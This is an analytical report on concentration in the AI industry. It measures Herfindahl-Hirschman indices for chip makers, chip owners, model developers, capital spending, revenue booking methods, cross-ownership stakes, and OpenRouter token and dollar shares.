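OpenAI, a rival of Anthropic, told its investors in a memo that Anthropic had 1.4 GW of computing capacity. That would be about three-quarters of OpenAI's capacity, although Anthropic reportedly spent only 42 percent as much on cloud computing in 2025. Cheaper chips or rapid growth late in the year could explain the difference. The estimates for DeepMind and Meta are weakest on how computing is split within the parent company. Google has said that around half of its computing for machine learning goes to its cloud business, but that half also includes some work for DeepMind's models. The researchers describe part of their Meta estimate as "vibe-sy".

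### The same chips counted three ways

The three attributions give very different indices for the same date.

| Attribution | Largest shares | Base | Lowest possible HHI | Plausible ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maker | Nvidia 65%, Google 18–19% | 20 million sold | 4,570 | 4,870 |
| Owner | Google 25%, Microsoft 17%, Amazon 12–13%, Meta 11%, Oracle 5% | 20 million sold | 1,270 | 1,360 |
| User | OpenAI 11%, DeepMind 10%, Anthropic 7%, Meta's lab 6%, SpaceXAI 4% | 16 million running | 325 | 1,000 |

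The range by maker is narrow because Nvidia contributes more than 4,200 points. Its share is based on sales of over 13 million H100e, and Google's on about 3.7 million H100e of TPUs. The gap between them may be closing a little. According to Voronoi's *Ranked The Companies That Sell the Most AI Chips*, Nvidia shipped 2.96 million H100e in the last quarter of 2025 and Google shipped 976,000, or 22 percent of the five-maker total. The index for these shipments is about 4,820, which is no lower than the index for the whole stock, because the three smaller makers, AMD, Amazon and Huawei, together had only 13 percent.

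The owners' shares come from the totals in Network World's *Google owns the most AI compute, and it built it its way* (2026): about 5 million H100e for Google, just under 3.5 million for Microsoft, 2.5 million for Amazon, 2.25 million for Meta and just over 1 million for Oracle. These five give an index of about 1,240, and CoreWeave and xAI add about 25 points. The ceiling assumes that no other owner was bigger than CoreWeave. The result is equivalent to having seven or eight equal owners and is well below the merger agencies' threshold of 1,800.

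Ownership of computing power is becoming more concentrated. Epoch AI estimates that the five hyperscalers' combined share rose from 63 percent in early 2024 to 71 percent at the end of 2025. A company that builds its own chips instead of relying on Nvidia can increase concentration among owners while reducing it among makers, as Google has done with its TPUs. Without the TPUs, Nvidia would have about 80 percent of the remaining computing power, the maker index would be above 6,300, and the owner index would fall below 1,000. This calculation ignores the Nvidia chips Google would presumably have bought instead.

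The user index is a weak lower bound. It covers five developers with a combined 6.1 million H100e, about 38 percent of the running stock, and treats everyone else as infinitely small. If some of the other users were as large as OpenAI, the index could be three times as high. Microsoft and Amazon are the obvious candidates, since both have AI laboratories of unknown size. The plausible values are equivalent to between ten and thirty-one equal users, all less concentrated than ownership.

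The result also depends on the installation delay. With a two-quarter delay, the running stock falls to 12 million H100e and the estimates for DeepMind and Meta's lab also fall, which raises the five developers' share to about 47 percent and the lower bound to about 490. The conclusion that they "probably" used less than half of the world's AI computing power still holds, but narrowly.

One could also reasonably count companies instead of laboratories. Google and Meta use many of the chips that their AI laboratories do not use to run recommender systems, which choose the posts, videos and advertisements that people see. Including the computing power for these systems would give Google about 2.3 million H100e and Meta about 1.8 million. The five companies would then have 48 percent even with the shorter lag, and the lower bound would be about 525. Whether to include recommender systems depends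 on whether the question is about frontier AI or AI in general.

The researchers exclude chips that run OpenAI's models on Microsoft's own cloud service, because OpenAI can't redirect them to research and, since a renegotiation in April 2026, has received no share of the revenue they earn. Counting them could raise OpenAI's figure by up to a quarter. The researchers do include the comparable chips for Anthropic, because Anthropic pays for them.

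### Why published shares for the hyperscalers differ

Published figures for the hyperscalers' combined share vary. Network World reported on 10 April 2026 that it was more than 60 percent, and an Epoch AI newsletter put it at about two-thirds. Epoch AI's launch announcement, *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026), now gives over 70 percent.

A counting error probably explains most of the difference. Epoch AI's *Changelog* (2026) for the ownership data records that, until a correction on 15 April, Oracle's Nvidia chips were counted under both Oracle and "Other", which inflated the world total by about 1 million H100e. The five hyperscalers' 14.25 million is 68 percent of 21 million and 71 percent of 20 million, so the correction could raise their share without any change in their holdings. The older version of the series also showed an upward trend, starting at around 60 percent.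 But anyone comparing a figure published before the correction with a later one could mistake the correction for several months of consolidation.

### Further up the supply chain

Chips pass through several production steps before anyone can own or rent them, and Akimitsu collected leading shares for most of these steps. The last three values below are minimums implied by those shares.

| Step | Leading share | HHI |
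|---|---|---|
| Chip design software | 74% (three firms) | 2,030 |
| High-bandwidth memory | 57% (one firm) | 4,174 |
| Advanced packaging | 90% (TSMC) | 8,100 |
| Extreme-ultraviolet lithography | 100% (ASML) | 10,000 |
| Chip factory equipment | 70% (five firms) | at least 980 |
| Silicon wafers | 90% (five firms) | at least 1,620 |
| AI chips | 86% (one firm) | at least 7,400 |

Akimitsu's figure for Nvidia's share of AI chips is far above the 65 percent it has when measured in H100 equivalents (H100e). Akimitsu took the figure from analysts' estimates, which probably cover chips sold on the open market and so leave out most of Google's. Nvidia is close to a monopolist by that count, but in H100e it has one large competitor, Google, which until recently did not sell its chips to anyone.

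The higher figure is more relevant to a developer that wants to buy chips outright, while the lower one is better for judging how much of the world's AI runs on Nvidia's hardware. Neither figure shows how much chip companies depend on the same suppliers. TSMC makes both Google's TPUs and Nvidia's chips, so a shift from Nvidia to Google does little to reduce dependence on TSMC.

Akimitsu's index of 1,410 for cloud infrastructure uses revenue as a stand-in for capacity. The three largest cloud providers, Amazon, Google and Microsoft, have 63 percent of the cloud market and own about 55 percent of AI computing power. Meta owns 11 percent of AI computing power but has no cloud division, so it does not appear in cloud revenue.

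### Who can train the largest models?

A developer's share of chips differs from its training compute, the number of calculations used to produce one model. Counting the developers whose models exceed a high training-compute threshold would show how many organisations had completed a very large training run. Any such count is now seriously incomplete, because Epoch AI has only limited data on the training compute of closed frontier models since early 2025.

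Developers' disclosures mostly cover older models. Meta trained Llama 3 405B, released in 2024, on 16,000 H100s, using about twice as much computation as OpenAI used for GPT-4. xAI trained Grok 2 on 20,000 H100s. Meta later used 32,000 for Llama 4 Behemoth, the largest training run it disclosed in 2025, but never released the model.

The documentation of open-weight models does not fill the gap. Hugging Face's *AI Hardware Choices are Highly Variable and Sparsely Disclosed* examined the 4,000 most-downloaded models on its platform in May 2026. It found only one notable laboratory, the Chinese developer Zhipu AI, whose documents recorded training on Huawei's chips. DeepSeek has not disclosed any such training, although the press has widely reported it.

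Chip counts give some idea of who could train a large model. Llama 3 405B was trained on 16,000 H100s, about a thousandth of the computing power that was running at the end of 2025, so hundreds of organisations could in principle rent enough to repeat that run. But the largest training runs have been growing four- to fivefold a year. At that rate, the largest run at any time will be between a sixteenth and a twenty-fifth of the size of the largest one two years later. The number of developers above a fixed threshold for training compute will therefore tend to rise, even if fewer and fewer can afford to train the newest models.

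As a substitute, Akimitsu counts the frontier models each organisation released, also using Epoch's data. There were 164 in 2025, and the index by developer was about 490, equivalent to twenty developers with equal shares. Every model has the same weight, so a company that releases five modest models counts for more than one that trains a single very large one. The count is better evidence of how many organisations take part than of how computing power is divided among them.

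Staying at the frontier also takes more computing power than final training runs use. In 2025, OpenAI used about half of its computing power for research and development and half for serving customers. In 2024, most of its research and development computing power went to experiments rather than the final training runs of finished models. A developer that had enough computing power for one enormous run, but not for the experiments before it, would probably have little chance of making that run succeed.

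### What a share of chips is worth

Chips are a base of power in Dahl's sense, and how much power they give their owners depends largely on whether others can get chips elsewhere. Owners other than the hyperscalers have 29 percent of the total, so Carmi Levy, an independent analyst quoted by Network World, went too far in arguing that hyperscalers can influence prices, terms and availability because customers have no other choice. His claim is closer to the truth for a developer that needs a million H100e at once, which is more than even CoreWeave owned.

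The estimates of chip share count available chips, whether or not they are in use, so they don't show how well the owner uses them. They also ignore cost. SemiAnalysis, an industry research firm, estimates that Google's newest TPUs cost 44 percent less per hour to own and run than Nvidia's GB200, at a similar peak speed. Google also doesn't pay a profit margin to an outside cloud company. DeepMind could therefore get considerably more computation than OpenAI for the same money.

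Ownership also doesn't show what the chips are used for. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* divides hyperscalers' use into cloud rental, work for their own AI laboratories, and products such as recommender systems, but does not rank the three by size. Meta has 11 percent of the world's AI computing power, more than OpenAI's share, but its AI laboratory probably had much less computing power than OpenAI did. Counting all of Meta's chips as capacity for frontier AI would roughly double the laboratory's apparent size.

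Dependence between developers and their suppliers is the hardest thing to infer from the shares. Even a developer that rents all its computing power may be essential to its supplier. One customer, almost certainly Microsoft, provided 72 percent of CoreWeave's revenue in 2025. Anthropic probably used more than half of the Trainium2 chips Amazon had deployed. If Anthropic left, Amazon would have to find other customers for a chip that few companies outside Amazon use at that scale.

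Renters can also spread their orders among several suppliers. OpenAI started with Microsoft and now also has agreements with Oracle, CoreWeave, Google and Amazon. Anthropic rents from Amazon, Google and CoreWeave, and since May 2026 also from SpaceX, which owns the competing developer SpaceXAI. Anthropic pays $1.25 billion a month for all of SpaceX's first large data centre and part of the second. Google, the world's largest owner of AI chips, agreed to rent 110,000 more from SpaceX from October 2026. These deals suggest that computing power is scarce even for the companies that have the most. Rental prices rose by about 30 percent in early 2026, which weakens the bargaining position of renters whose contracts are about to expire.

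Nvidia, the most powerful chipmaker, has some influence over who owns the chips. According to Epoch AI, it invests in neoclouds partly to stop a few hyperscalers from dominating demand for its chips. Some of the dispersion in ownership may therefore result from Nvidia's strategy.

### Could two laboratories take most of it?

OpenAI and Anthropic used about 18 percent of the running stock at the end of 2025, on the median estimates and the shorter lag. Epoch AI gives an illustration of how that could change. It starts with the two companies at 20 percent and assumes that their computing power quadruples every year while the world's triples. Their share after $t$ years is then

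$$s_t = 20\% \times \left(\tfrac{4}{3}\right)^t$$

which doubles in about two and a half years and passes 80 percent within five. If they divided that share equally, the user index would be at least 3,200, far above the current level among owners.

The assumed growth fits 2025 reasonably well. The median estimates imply that the two companies' computing power grew almost fivefold that year, or about fourfold using the spending-based figures for OpenAI, while the global stock roughly tripled. But this is only one year, and the result depends heavily on how much faster the companies grow than the world. If they grew only 10 percent faster each year, they would have about 32 percent of the global stock after five years.

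The illustration also becomes less plausible in its later years. Once the two laboratories used most of the world's AI chips, they could keep quadrupling their computing power only if the industry's total quadrupled too. The researchers calculate that this would require capital spending to more than double every year, starting from perhaps $1 trillion in 2027, which they think would be feasible only if AI had begun to speed up economic growth dramatically. Competitors, including Meta and the companies that run open-weight models, may also take some of the chip supply.

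There is no formal forecast of OpenAI's and Anthropic's computing power for 2026, but several figures suggest it will grow rapidly. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, testified that the company would spend $50 billion on computing power, about three times as much as in 2025. Anthropic reportedly planned to spend about $6 billion in the second quarter, close to its total for 2025. Outside forecasters expected each company to have 5 to 6 GW by the end of 2026, which would be roughly four times its computing power a year earlier, allowing for newer chips. The hyperscalers' spending plans imply that the global stock would triple again. On those assumptions, the two companies' share would rise from about 18 percent to about 24 percent by the end of 2026.

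## How concentrated are investment and revenue?

The hyperscalers' plans for data-centre spending also show how concentrated the money behind AI is. Other measures are investment in start-ups, revenue and profit, and different companies lead on each. Amazon has the largest spending plan for 2026. Anthropic took in more revenue than OpenAI in the third quarter, and neither made an operating profit.

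### Capital spending

Capital spending is what a company pays for things it will use for years, such as buildings, servers and chips. *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026) reports that Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft together spent more than $210 billion in the third quarter of 2026, 84 percent more than a year earlier. PYMNTS Intelligence's *Big Tech Doubles Capital Spending as AI Buyers Look for a Payoff* (2026) adds Oracle and puts the five companies' spending in the latest quarter at $230.4 billion.

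Working out shares requires a longer list. *Die 730-Milliarden-Dollar-Schlacht* (2026), an article on a German stock-market site, collected the 2026 plans of eight companies.

| Company | Planned spending ($ billion) | Share of the eight |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 220 | 23% |
| Google (Alphabet) | 200 | 21% |
| Microsoft | 170 | 17% |
| Meta | 140 | 14% |
| Oracle | 92.5 | 10% |
| SpaceX | 85.6 | 9% |
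| CoreWeave | 38 | 4% |
| Nebius | 27 | 3% |

The four largest companies account for 75 percent of this total, and the HHI is about 1,640. Both figures overstate concentration in the whole industry, because the list leaves out every other company that builds data centres. If the missing companies spent another $100 billion between them, each spending a small amount, the HHI would fall to about 1,350, close to the HHI for owners of AI chips. Oracle's figure covers a financial year ending in May 2027, while the others are for 2026.

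Spending shares are a rough guide to who will own the chips. Amazon plans to spend more than Google, but at the end of 2025 it owned only about half as much AI computing power. This is partly because Amazon's budget also pays for warehouses, just as SpaceX's presumably pays for rockets and satellites. Google also gets more computing power per dollar from its own chips. And a budget covers one year, while companies have built up their chips over several.

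PYMNTS Intelligence calculated that the five hyperscalers spent $31.8 billion more in the latest quarter than their operations generated in cash, and that only Microsoft's operations covered its spending. The others drew on reserves or raised money, so their future shares depend partly on what lenders and shareholders will tolerate.

### Private funding

OpenAI and Anthropic own few chips and have raised much of their money from private investors. Anthropic raised $65 billion in a single round in May 2026 at a valuation of $965 billion, according to Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Files Confidentially for IPO in Race With OpenAI* (2026). The round was fourteen times the company's 2025 revenue. OpenAI was raising money in November at a valuation of $1.25 trillion.

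Analysts often measure investment concentration as the share of all AI venture funding that went to the few largest rounds. This share varies widely from one period to the next. If every other AI start-up together raised $100 billion in a year, a single $65 billion round would give its recipient 39 percent of the total. If that company raised nothing the following year, its share would fall to zero, although it might still have most of the cash.

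Measured concentration also depends on what counts as venture funding. Amazon has invested about $18 billion in Anthropic and Google about $23 billion, and both also sell it computing power. A count limited to venture capital firms would miss that $41 billion. Anthropic's planned stock-market listing could raise up to $100 billion, which venture statistics would also leave out. Funding could therefore look less concentrated even as one of its largest recipients raised more than ever.

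### Annual revenue and run rates

Anthropic's October 2026 securities filing and its later amendment provide the firmest revenue figures for any independent model developer. The company took in nearly $4.6 billion in 2025. In the third quarter of 2026 alone it took in $16.96 billion, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic revised S-1* (2026), or almost $68 billion annualized. Its revenue for the twelve months to September 2026 was about $35 billion, calculated from the revenue per employee and headcount that Anthropic disclosed. All three annual figures are correct, but the largest is nearly fifteen times the smallest.

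Companies usually calculate a run rate from a recent period such as a month, so it can also exceed four times the latest quarter's revenue. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Q3 revenue soars nearly 50% to US$10 billion* (2026) reported third-quarter revenue equivalent to $40 billion a year. OpenAI's run rate soon after the quarter ended was about $50 billion, because sales had grown during the quarter. It was still at that level two months later, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s Annualized Revenue Holds at About $50 Billion Through November* (2026).

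OpenAI's annualized revenue was $50 billion by its own accounting method, according to Mills (2026) in *OpenAI annualized revenue $20 billion less than previously reported*. Nine days earlier, in September 2026, Mills (2026) had reported in *Scoop* that OpenAI's run rate was nearing $70 billion, which seemed to put it back ahead of Anthropic, whose run rate had been about $65 billion in July. The $70 billion figure was an attempt to restate OpenAI's revenue by Anthropic's method.

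### Gross and net booking

Anthropic and OpenAI record sales made through cloud providers differently. A business can buy access to Claude, Anthropic's model, through its existing account with Amazon, Google or Microsoft. The cloud provider bills the customer, keeps a fee and passes the rest on. Anthropic books the customer's whole payment as revenue and the fee as an expense (gross booking). OpenAI books only its own share of certain partner sales (net booking). Mills reports that both methods comply with American accounting rules.

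The companies' contracts differ as well as their bookkeeping. Epoch AI notes that Anthropic pays for the computing power behind its cloud sales and reportedly gives the cloud provider about half of the gross margin, which is the revenue left after that cost. Before 2026, OpenAI booked 20 percent of the revenue from products that Microsoft ran on OpenAI's models, and Microsoft paid for the computing. On these terms, if a customer spent $100 under each arrangement and the computing cost $50, Anthropic would keep about $25 and OpenAI would keep $20.

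| | Anthropic's arrangement | OpenAI's with Microsoft, before 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Customer pays | $100 | $100 |
| Developer books as revenue | $100 | $20 |
| Developer pays for computing | $50 | $0 |
| Developer pays the cloud in fees | $25 | $0 |
| Developer keeps | $25 | $20 |

Anthropic records five times as much revenue as OpenAI, although customers spent the same amount on each and Anthropic keeps only $5 more. Anthropic's share of the recorded revenue from these sales would be 83 percent.

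The fees Anthropic pays on sales through cloud marketplaces have grown quickly. Reuters' *Anthropic IPO prospectus lays bare deep dependence on Big Tech partners* (2026) found that these sales came to about $2.16 billion in 2025, 47 percent of Anthropic's revenue, and that Anthropic paid roughly $351 million in fees on them, or 16 cents per dollar. (Before the filing appeared, Epoch AI had used the fees to estimate these sales at only about $1 billion.) In the first half of 2026, cloud providers sold 48 percent of Anthropic's $16.3 billion, and its fees to channel partners rose by $2.7 billion from a year earlier, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic grows more reliant on Google, Amazon, Microsoft* (2026). The increase equals about 35 cents per dollar of those sales. If the fee is half of the gross margin, it probably rose because the margin on these sales roughly doubled.

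OpenAI has told investors that gross booking inflates Anthropic's revenue by billions of dollars. Anthropic replied that it is the "principal" in the sale because it sets the prices and delivers the service. OpenAI's claim would have been exaggerated for 2025, when the fees were 8 percent of revenue, but it was accurate by mid-2026, when they were about 17 percent.

The choice of method changes the two companies' relative shares, but by less than the single sale suggests. The second row below subtracts fees from Anthropic's third-quarter revenue at the first-half rate, and the third raises OpenAI's revenue in the same proportion as the restated run rate.

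| Basis | Anthropic ($ billion) | OpenAI ($ billion) | Anthropic's share of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Third-quarter revenue, as each books it | 17.0 | 10.0 | 63% |
| The same, Anthropic net of cloud fees | 14.2 | 10.0 | 59% |
| The same, OpenAI grossed up | 17.0 | 14.0 | 55% |
| Run rates as reported in September | 65 (July) | 70 (grossed up) | 48% |

Anthropic leads in the first three rows, which cover the same quarter and differ only in accounting. It trails only in the last row, which compares figures from different dates. The mismatched dates therefore distorted the comparison more than the accounting differences did.

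Under the new agreement with Microsoft that OpenAI (2026) announced in April, OpenAI's revenue no longer includes any of what customers pay Microsoft for OpenAI's models. That spending belongs under OpenAI in a measure of which models customers pay for, and under Microsoft in a measure of which company collects the money.

Revenue can't be used to calculate a concentration index for the whole model layer, because two of the largest developers, Google and Meta, have no comparable revenue figure. Google sells its models through its cloud and subscription businesses, and Meta uses its own mostly inside its apps.

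### One dollar at several layers

Much of the money that customers pay a developer soon becomes revenue for its suppliers and distributors. Anthropic spent $8.95 billion on computing and infrastructure in the first half of 2026, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing opens the books* (2026). Including the cloud fees, about $72 of every $100 in Anthropic's revenue went to suppliers and distributors, most of them large cloud and chip companies. The cloud companies spend part of this money on chips, and the chip designers pay TSMC to make them.

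Adding up revenue across the layers would therefore count the same dollar three or four times. Economists avoid this by using value added, which is a company's revenue minus what it pays other companies for inputs. By this measure, Anthropic accounted for roughly $28 of each $100. The figure is rough because some of the computing went into training future models, but it reflects Anthropic's place in the whole chain much better than its revenue does.

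The Next Web's *Microsoft's AI business is booming* describes a filing that put Microsoft's income from OpenAI at $24.1 billion in a year, roughly two-thirds of Microsoft's AI business on Bloomberg's estimate. Much of that income was OpenAI's payments for computing. A table listing the two companies' AI revenues side by side would therefore make them look like separate sellers, even though OpenAI was Microsoft's main AI customer.

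### Profit

Of the four kinds of money, profit ought to be the best guide to market power, because a firm that can raise prices without losing customers should earn more than its costs. But the HHI only works with positive shares, and the leading developers mostly report losses. Anthropic had an operating profit of $974 million in the second quarter of 2026 but an operating loss of $567 million in the third. OpenAI's operating loss in the third quarter was $10.9 billion, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Revenue Hits $10 Billion As Losses Mount* (2026).

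Both companies could have market power despite these losses, because they spend heavily on models they have yet to sell. Anthropic's computing costs fell from about $2.00 per dollar of revenue in the first half of 2025 to $0.55 a year later. That could come from higher prices, cheaper computing, or spreading training costs over far more customers, but only higher prices would be a sign of market power.

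Net profit is even less useful here. Anthropic's net loss for the first half of 2026 was $80.7 billion, of which $72.4 billion came from a change in the value of convertible notes (loans that investors can swap for shares) and similar instruments. As Anthropic's valuation rises, the notes become worth more to their holders, and accounting rules treat the increase as a loss for the company. Ranking developers by net profit would therefore place Anthropic near the bottom largely because its valuation rose.

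### The study with the falling index

*Tiered Super-Moore's Law* provides the best-known evidence that the market for models is becoming less concentrated, with the HHI falling from 4,558 to 2,086. More than half of that fall came in the first year, when the index dropped to 3,215. In the last year it fell only about 200 points. The study already calls the market "moderately concentrated", but the current American threshold for a highly concentrated market is 1,800, and at the last year's pace the index would not reach that level until the middle of 2027.

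The more serious problem is that readers can't tell what the study's market shares measure. The study combines the prices of 318 models on OpenRouter on one day in March 2026, Epoch AI's records of notable models, and 62 price records from company announcements and industry reports. None of these sources records how much any company sold. The author, Mingdeng Du, acknowledges this and says the market shares are "proxy-based", but never states what the proxy is.

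Du's figures for DeepSeek suggest that the proxy is closer to usage than to revenue. They show DeepSeek's market share rising from zero to 13 percent within eighteen months. In early 2025, DeepSeek charged $0.55 per million input tokens for its R1 model, while OpenAI charged $15 for o1, a comparable model. At those prices, DeepSeek had to sell about 27 input tokens to earn as much as OpenAI earned from one. A 13 percent share of revenue is therefore possible but seems unlikely.

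Du concludes that the market is "self-correcting toward competitive equilibrium" and that antitrust action is less urgent. The study's price data partly support this. In the third quarter of 2024, models that reason at length before answering cost 83 times as much as ordinary models, and R1's arrival later pushed that ratio below one. But the ratio rose to 23 in the next quarter, when OpenAI released o3. Competition can remove a price premium, but the leader can restore one with a better model.

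### Surveys of business spending

Surveys of business customers measure money more directly, but investors in the leading developers run the two best-known ones. *The Multi-Lab Enterprise* (Costa, 2026) compares them. Menlo Ventures, a venture capital firm that has invested in Anthropic, surveyed about 500 decision-makers at American companies in November 2025 and ranked Anthropic first in business spending on language models.

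| Share of business spending (Menlo Ventures) | 2023 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 50% | 27% |
| Anthropic | 12% | 40% |
| Google | 7% | 21% |
| Everyone else | 31% | 12% |

Andreessen Horowitz, an investor in OpenAI, surveyed 100 executives at very large companies in January 2026. It found that 78 percent of the companies regularly used OpenAI's models and 44 percent regularly used Anthropic's.

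Each survey favours the company its publisher has invested in, which could reflect bias, but the surveys also measure different things. A company that uses OpenAI for a few small tasks and Anthropic for most of its programming counts once for each in an adoption survey, but mostly for Anthropic in a spending survey. An independent panel of about 1,000 companies found adoption of about 85 percent for OpenAI and 55 percent for Anthropic, close to Andreessen Horowitz's result. The difference between adoption and spending therefore probably explains much of the gap, though no equally independent source supports Menlo's spending shares. Adoption figures also add up to more than 100 percent, so they are unsuitable for calculating an HHI.

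Menlo's 40 percent share for Anthropic can apply to only part of what companies spend on generative AI. According to its accounts, Anthropic's total revenue in 2025 was nearly $4.6 billion. If that was 40 percent of a market, the market was worth at most $11.5 billion, less than a third of the $37 billion that Menlo says companies spent on generative AI that year. Companies spent the rest on applications, infrastructure and other things outside the model market.

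Even if the shares are right, they don't show that the market is opening up. The three named companies' shares alone give an HHI of 2,770 for 2025, and the remaining 12 percent of the market can add at most 144 points. The range for 2023 is wider, from about 2,690 to 3,650, because the companies holding nearly a third of the market are unnamed. The index may have fallen by up to a quarter or risen slightly, whereas Du's fell by more than half over a similar period. OpenAI lost nearly half of its share, but most of what it lost appears to have gone to two large rivals.

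Customers also seem to change suppliers less often than these shifts suggest. Menlo found that only 11 percent of companies had switched in the past year, while 66 percent had moved to a newer model from a supplier they already used. New spending can go to a different company without anyone leaving the old one. However, Anthropic's customers have some power over it, because two unnamed customers each provided 12 percent of its revenue in 2025 and many of the largest have no long-term contract.

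### Suppliers that are also owners

Shares of revenue and spending are calculated as if companies were separate, but several of these companies own stakes in others. Economists call it cross-ownership when a company holds shares in a competitor or business partner. Hindustan Times, citing Bloomberg's calculations from the filing, reports that Amazon owns roughly 9 percent of Anthropic and Google at least 6.6 percent. Amazon also holds notes that could convert into another 11 percent. Amazon's stake is capped at 12 percent and Google's at 14.99 percent, but each company can waive its own cap. Microsoft is a major shareholder in OpenAI.

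Money flows both ways between Anthropic and its cloud providers. Anthropic has promised to spend at least $114.5 billion with Google through 2033 and $110 billion with Amazon through 2036, whether or not it uses the capacity. Both companies also distribute Claude and make rival models. Anthropic warned investors that they can see its prices and might favour their own models.

Investment and trade also reinforce each other in companies' accounts. When Anthropic grows, Amazon gains both as a supplier and as an owner. Fortune (2026) reported that Amazon's holdings in Anthropic were worth about $74 billion on paper, at a valuation that has since more than doubled.

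### The modified HHI

Economists have a version of the HHI that tries to include ownership. Bresnahan and Salop proposed it in 1986, and O'Brien and Salop extended it in *Competitive Effects of Partial Ownership* (2000). The modified HHI adds a term for every pair of competing firms:

$$MHHI = HHI + \sum_{j}\sum_{k \neq j} s_j s_k \,\frac{\sum_i \gamma_{ij}\,\beta_{ik}}{\sum_i \gamma_{ij}\,\beta_{ij}}$$

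Here $s_j$ is firm $j$'s market share in percent, $\beta_{ik}$ is the fraction of firm $k$'s profits that go to owner $i$, and $\gamma_{ij}$ is owner $i$'s fraction of control over firm $j$. If firm $j$'s managers serve its owners in proportion to each owner's control, the ratio is the weight they give to a dollar of firm $k$'s profit relative to a dollar of firm $j$'s.

A market split equally between two firms has an ordinary HHI of 5,000. If the same two investors each own half of both firms, neither firm benefits its owners by taking customers from the other. The ratio is then 1 in both directions, the extra term is $2 \times 50 \times 50 = 5{,}000$, and the modified HHI is 10,000, the same as for a monopoly.

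The effect of Google's stake in Anthropic is much smaller. On Menlo's 2025 shares, with a 6.6 percent stake and no control, Google's managers would give each dollar of Anthropic's profit a weight of 0.066. The index rises by

$$21 \times 40 \times 0.066 \approx 55$$

points, compared with 1,680 if Google bought Anthropic outright. At the 14.99 percent ceiling, the increase would be 126 points.

The result is very different if the stake carries votes. Suppose Google had 6.6 percent of the votes and countless tiny investors held the rest. None of the small investors has enough control to count in the formula, so it treats Anthropic's managers as working for Google alone and valuing a dollar of Google's profit about fifteen times as highly as a dollar of Anthropic's. The extra term exceeds 12,000 points, which makes the index higher than it would be for a monopoly. Applying the modified HHI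 to AI companies therefore requires knowing who controls them, not only what percentage each investor owns.

Economists have debated this index mainly over airlines, because a few large fund managers own shares in most American carriers. Azar, Schmalz and Tecu found in *Anticompetitive Effects of Common Ownership* (2018) that common ownership was associated with fares 3 to 7 percent higher. Dennis, Gerardi and Schenone replied in *Common Ownership Does Not Have Anticompetitive Effects in the Airline Industry* (2022) that the link came from the market shares used to calculate the index, not from the ownership data. Critics also doubt that a fund manager with a few percent of every airline would tell any of them to compete less.

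That last doubt is weaker for AI because Google is not a passive fund. Its managers set the prices of its models and know that it owns part of Anthropic. But an increase of 55 points gives them only a weak reason to compete less hard. Google's income from selling computing power to Anthropic is probably a stronger reason, and the formula leaves it out.

The modified HHI also covers only rivals in the same market, so it doesn't measure dependence on suppliers. Anthropic told investors that moving its work to other cloud providers would be "costly, time-consuming". It has also agreed to buy up to $120.5 billion of computing power from SpaceXAI, a rival developer. Supply contracts like this one don't raise the index, even if they limit what Anthropic can do.

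## How concentrated is the use of AI models?

A developer can serve many people and collect little revenue from them, as most makers of open-weight models do. Analysts therefore measure use as well as revenue, commonly by counting the models on offer, the people who use them, the requests those people send, the tokens the models process, or the dollars customers spend. Much of the public evidence comes from OpenRouter, whose market has 85 makers or the equivalent of about three, depending on the count.

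### Models on offer

Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues (2025), in *The Emerging Market for Intelligence*, counted what developers could buy, using OpenRouter's public pages and old copies of them saved by the Internet Archive. The pages list each model's maker, the companies that host it, their prices and the tokens it processed. The daily figures are complete from January 2025 and patchy back to July 2023. Two of the four researchers worked at Microsoft, and the study also uses records from its Azure cloud, which show how much each business customer used each model from July 2023 to June 2025.

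During 2025, the number of models rose from 253 to 651 and the number of makers from 43 to 85. Nearly all the new makers released open-weight models. By December, 75 makers had open-weight models and 10 had closed ones, and the number with closed models had not changed since April. These totals are cumulative, so they include some models that their makers had withdrawn.

A plain count is the Hill number with $q = 0$, which gives the highest estimate of how many makers matter. It still shows that entry is easy for open-weight developers and rare for closed ones. Demirer and colleagues attribute the difference to the data, computing power and expertise that training a frontier model requires.

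### Changing leaders

The leading model maker on OpenRouter changed several times in 2025, but concentration among makers stayed roughly level. Anthropic had about half of all tokens early in the year. Google passed it and had just over 40 percent by midyear. In late August, xAI (now SpaceXAI) took share from both with a cheap coding model, Grok Code Fast 1. Throughout the year, the largest maker had between a quarter and a half of the tokens, and the runner-up had 15 to 30 percent.

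Usage shifted even faster among individual models. The ten most-used models of December 2025 handled about 60 percent of the tokens, and none of them had existed in February. But much of that turnover happened inside one company. When Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet, use of Claude 3.5 Sonnet fell by nearly as much as use of the new model rose, while use of GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash hardly changed. This kind of switching does not show competition between companies, because the customers stayed with Anthropic.

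A concentration index measured on one date can't distinguish a market with a permanent leader from one where the leader changes every few months. The difference matters for market power because a leader that expects to lose its place soon has more reason to keep prices down.

### Tokens and dollars

A maker's share of dollars is its share of tokens multiplied by how expensive it is relative to the average:

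$$d_i = t_i \times \frac{P_i}{\bar{P}}$$

Here $t_i$ is maker $i$'s share of tokens, $P_i$ is its average price per token, and $\bar{P}$ is the average price across the whole market.

Suppose ten makers each have 10 percent of the tokens. One charges $10 per million tokens and the other nine charge 50 cents. The token HHI is 1,000, the lowest possible value for ten makers. For every ten million tokens, the expensive maker takes in $10 and the others $4.50 between them, so it has 69 percent of the dollars and each of the others has 3.4 percent. The dollar HHI is

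$$69.0^2 + 9 \times 3.45^2 \approx 4{,}860$$

which is about what two equal-sized makers would produce.

Prices can also make revenue less concentrated than token use. If a cheap maker has half the tokens at 50 cents per million, and five others have 10 percent each at $2.50, all six earn the same revenue. The token HHI is then 3,000 and the dollar HHI only 1,667. Whether revenue looks more concentrated than token use depends on whether the makers with large token shares charge higher prices.

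Makers of expensive models also had large shares of tokens on OpenRouter. Borri and colleagues calculated the index by maker for requests, tokens and dollars in the first week of January 2024 and in mid-April 2026.

| Count | HHI, January 2024 | HHI, April 2026 | Change | Effective number of makers, April 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Requests | 1,765 | 1,565 | −11% | 6.4 |
| Tokens | 1,509 | 1,117 | −26% | 9.0 |
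| Dollars | 1,996 | 3,436 | +72% | 2.9 |

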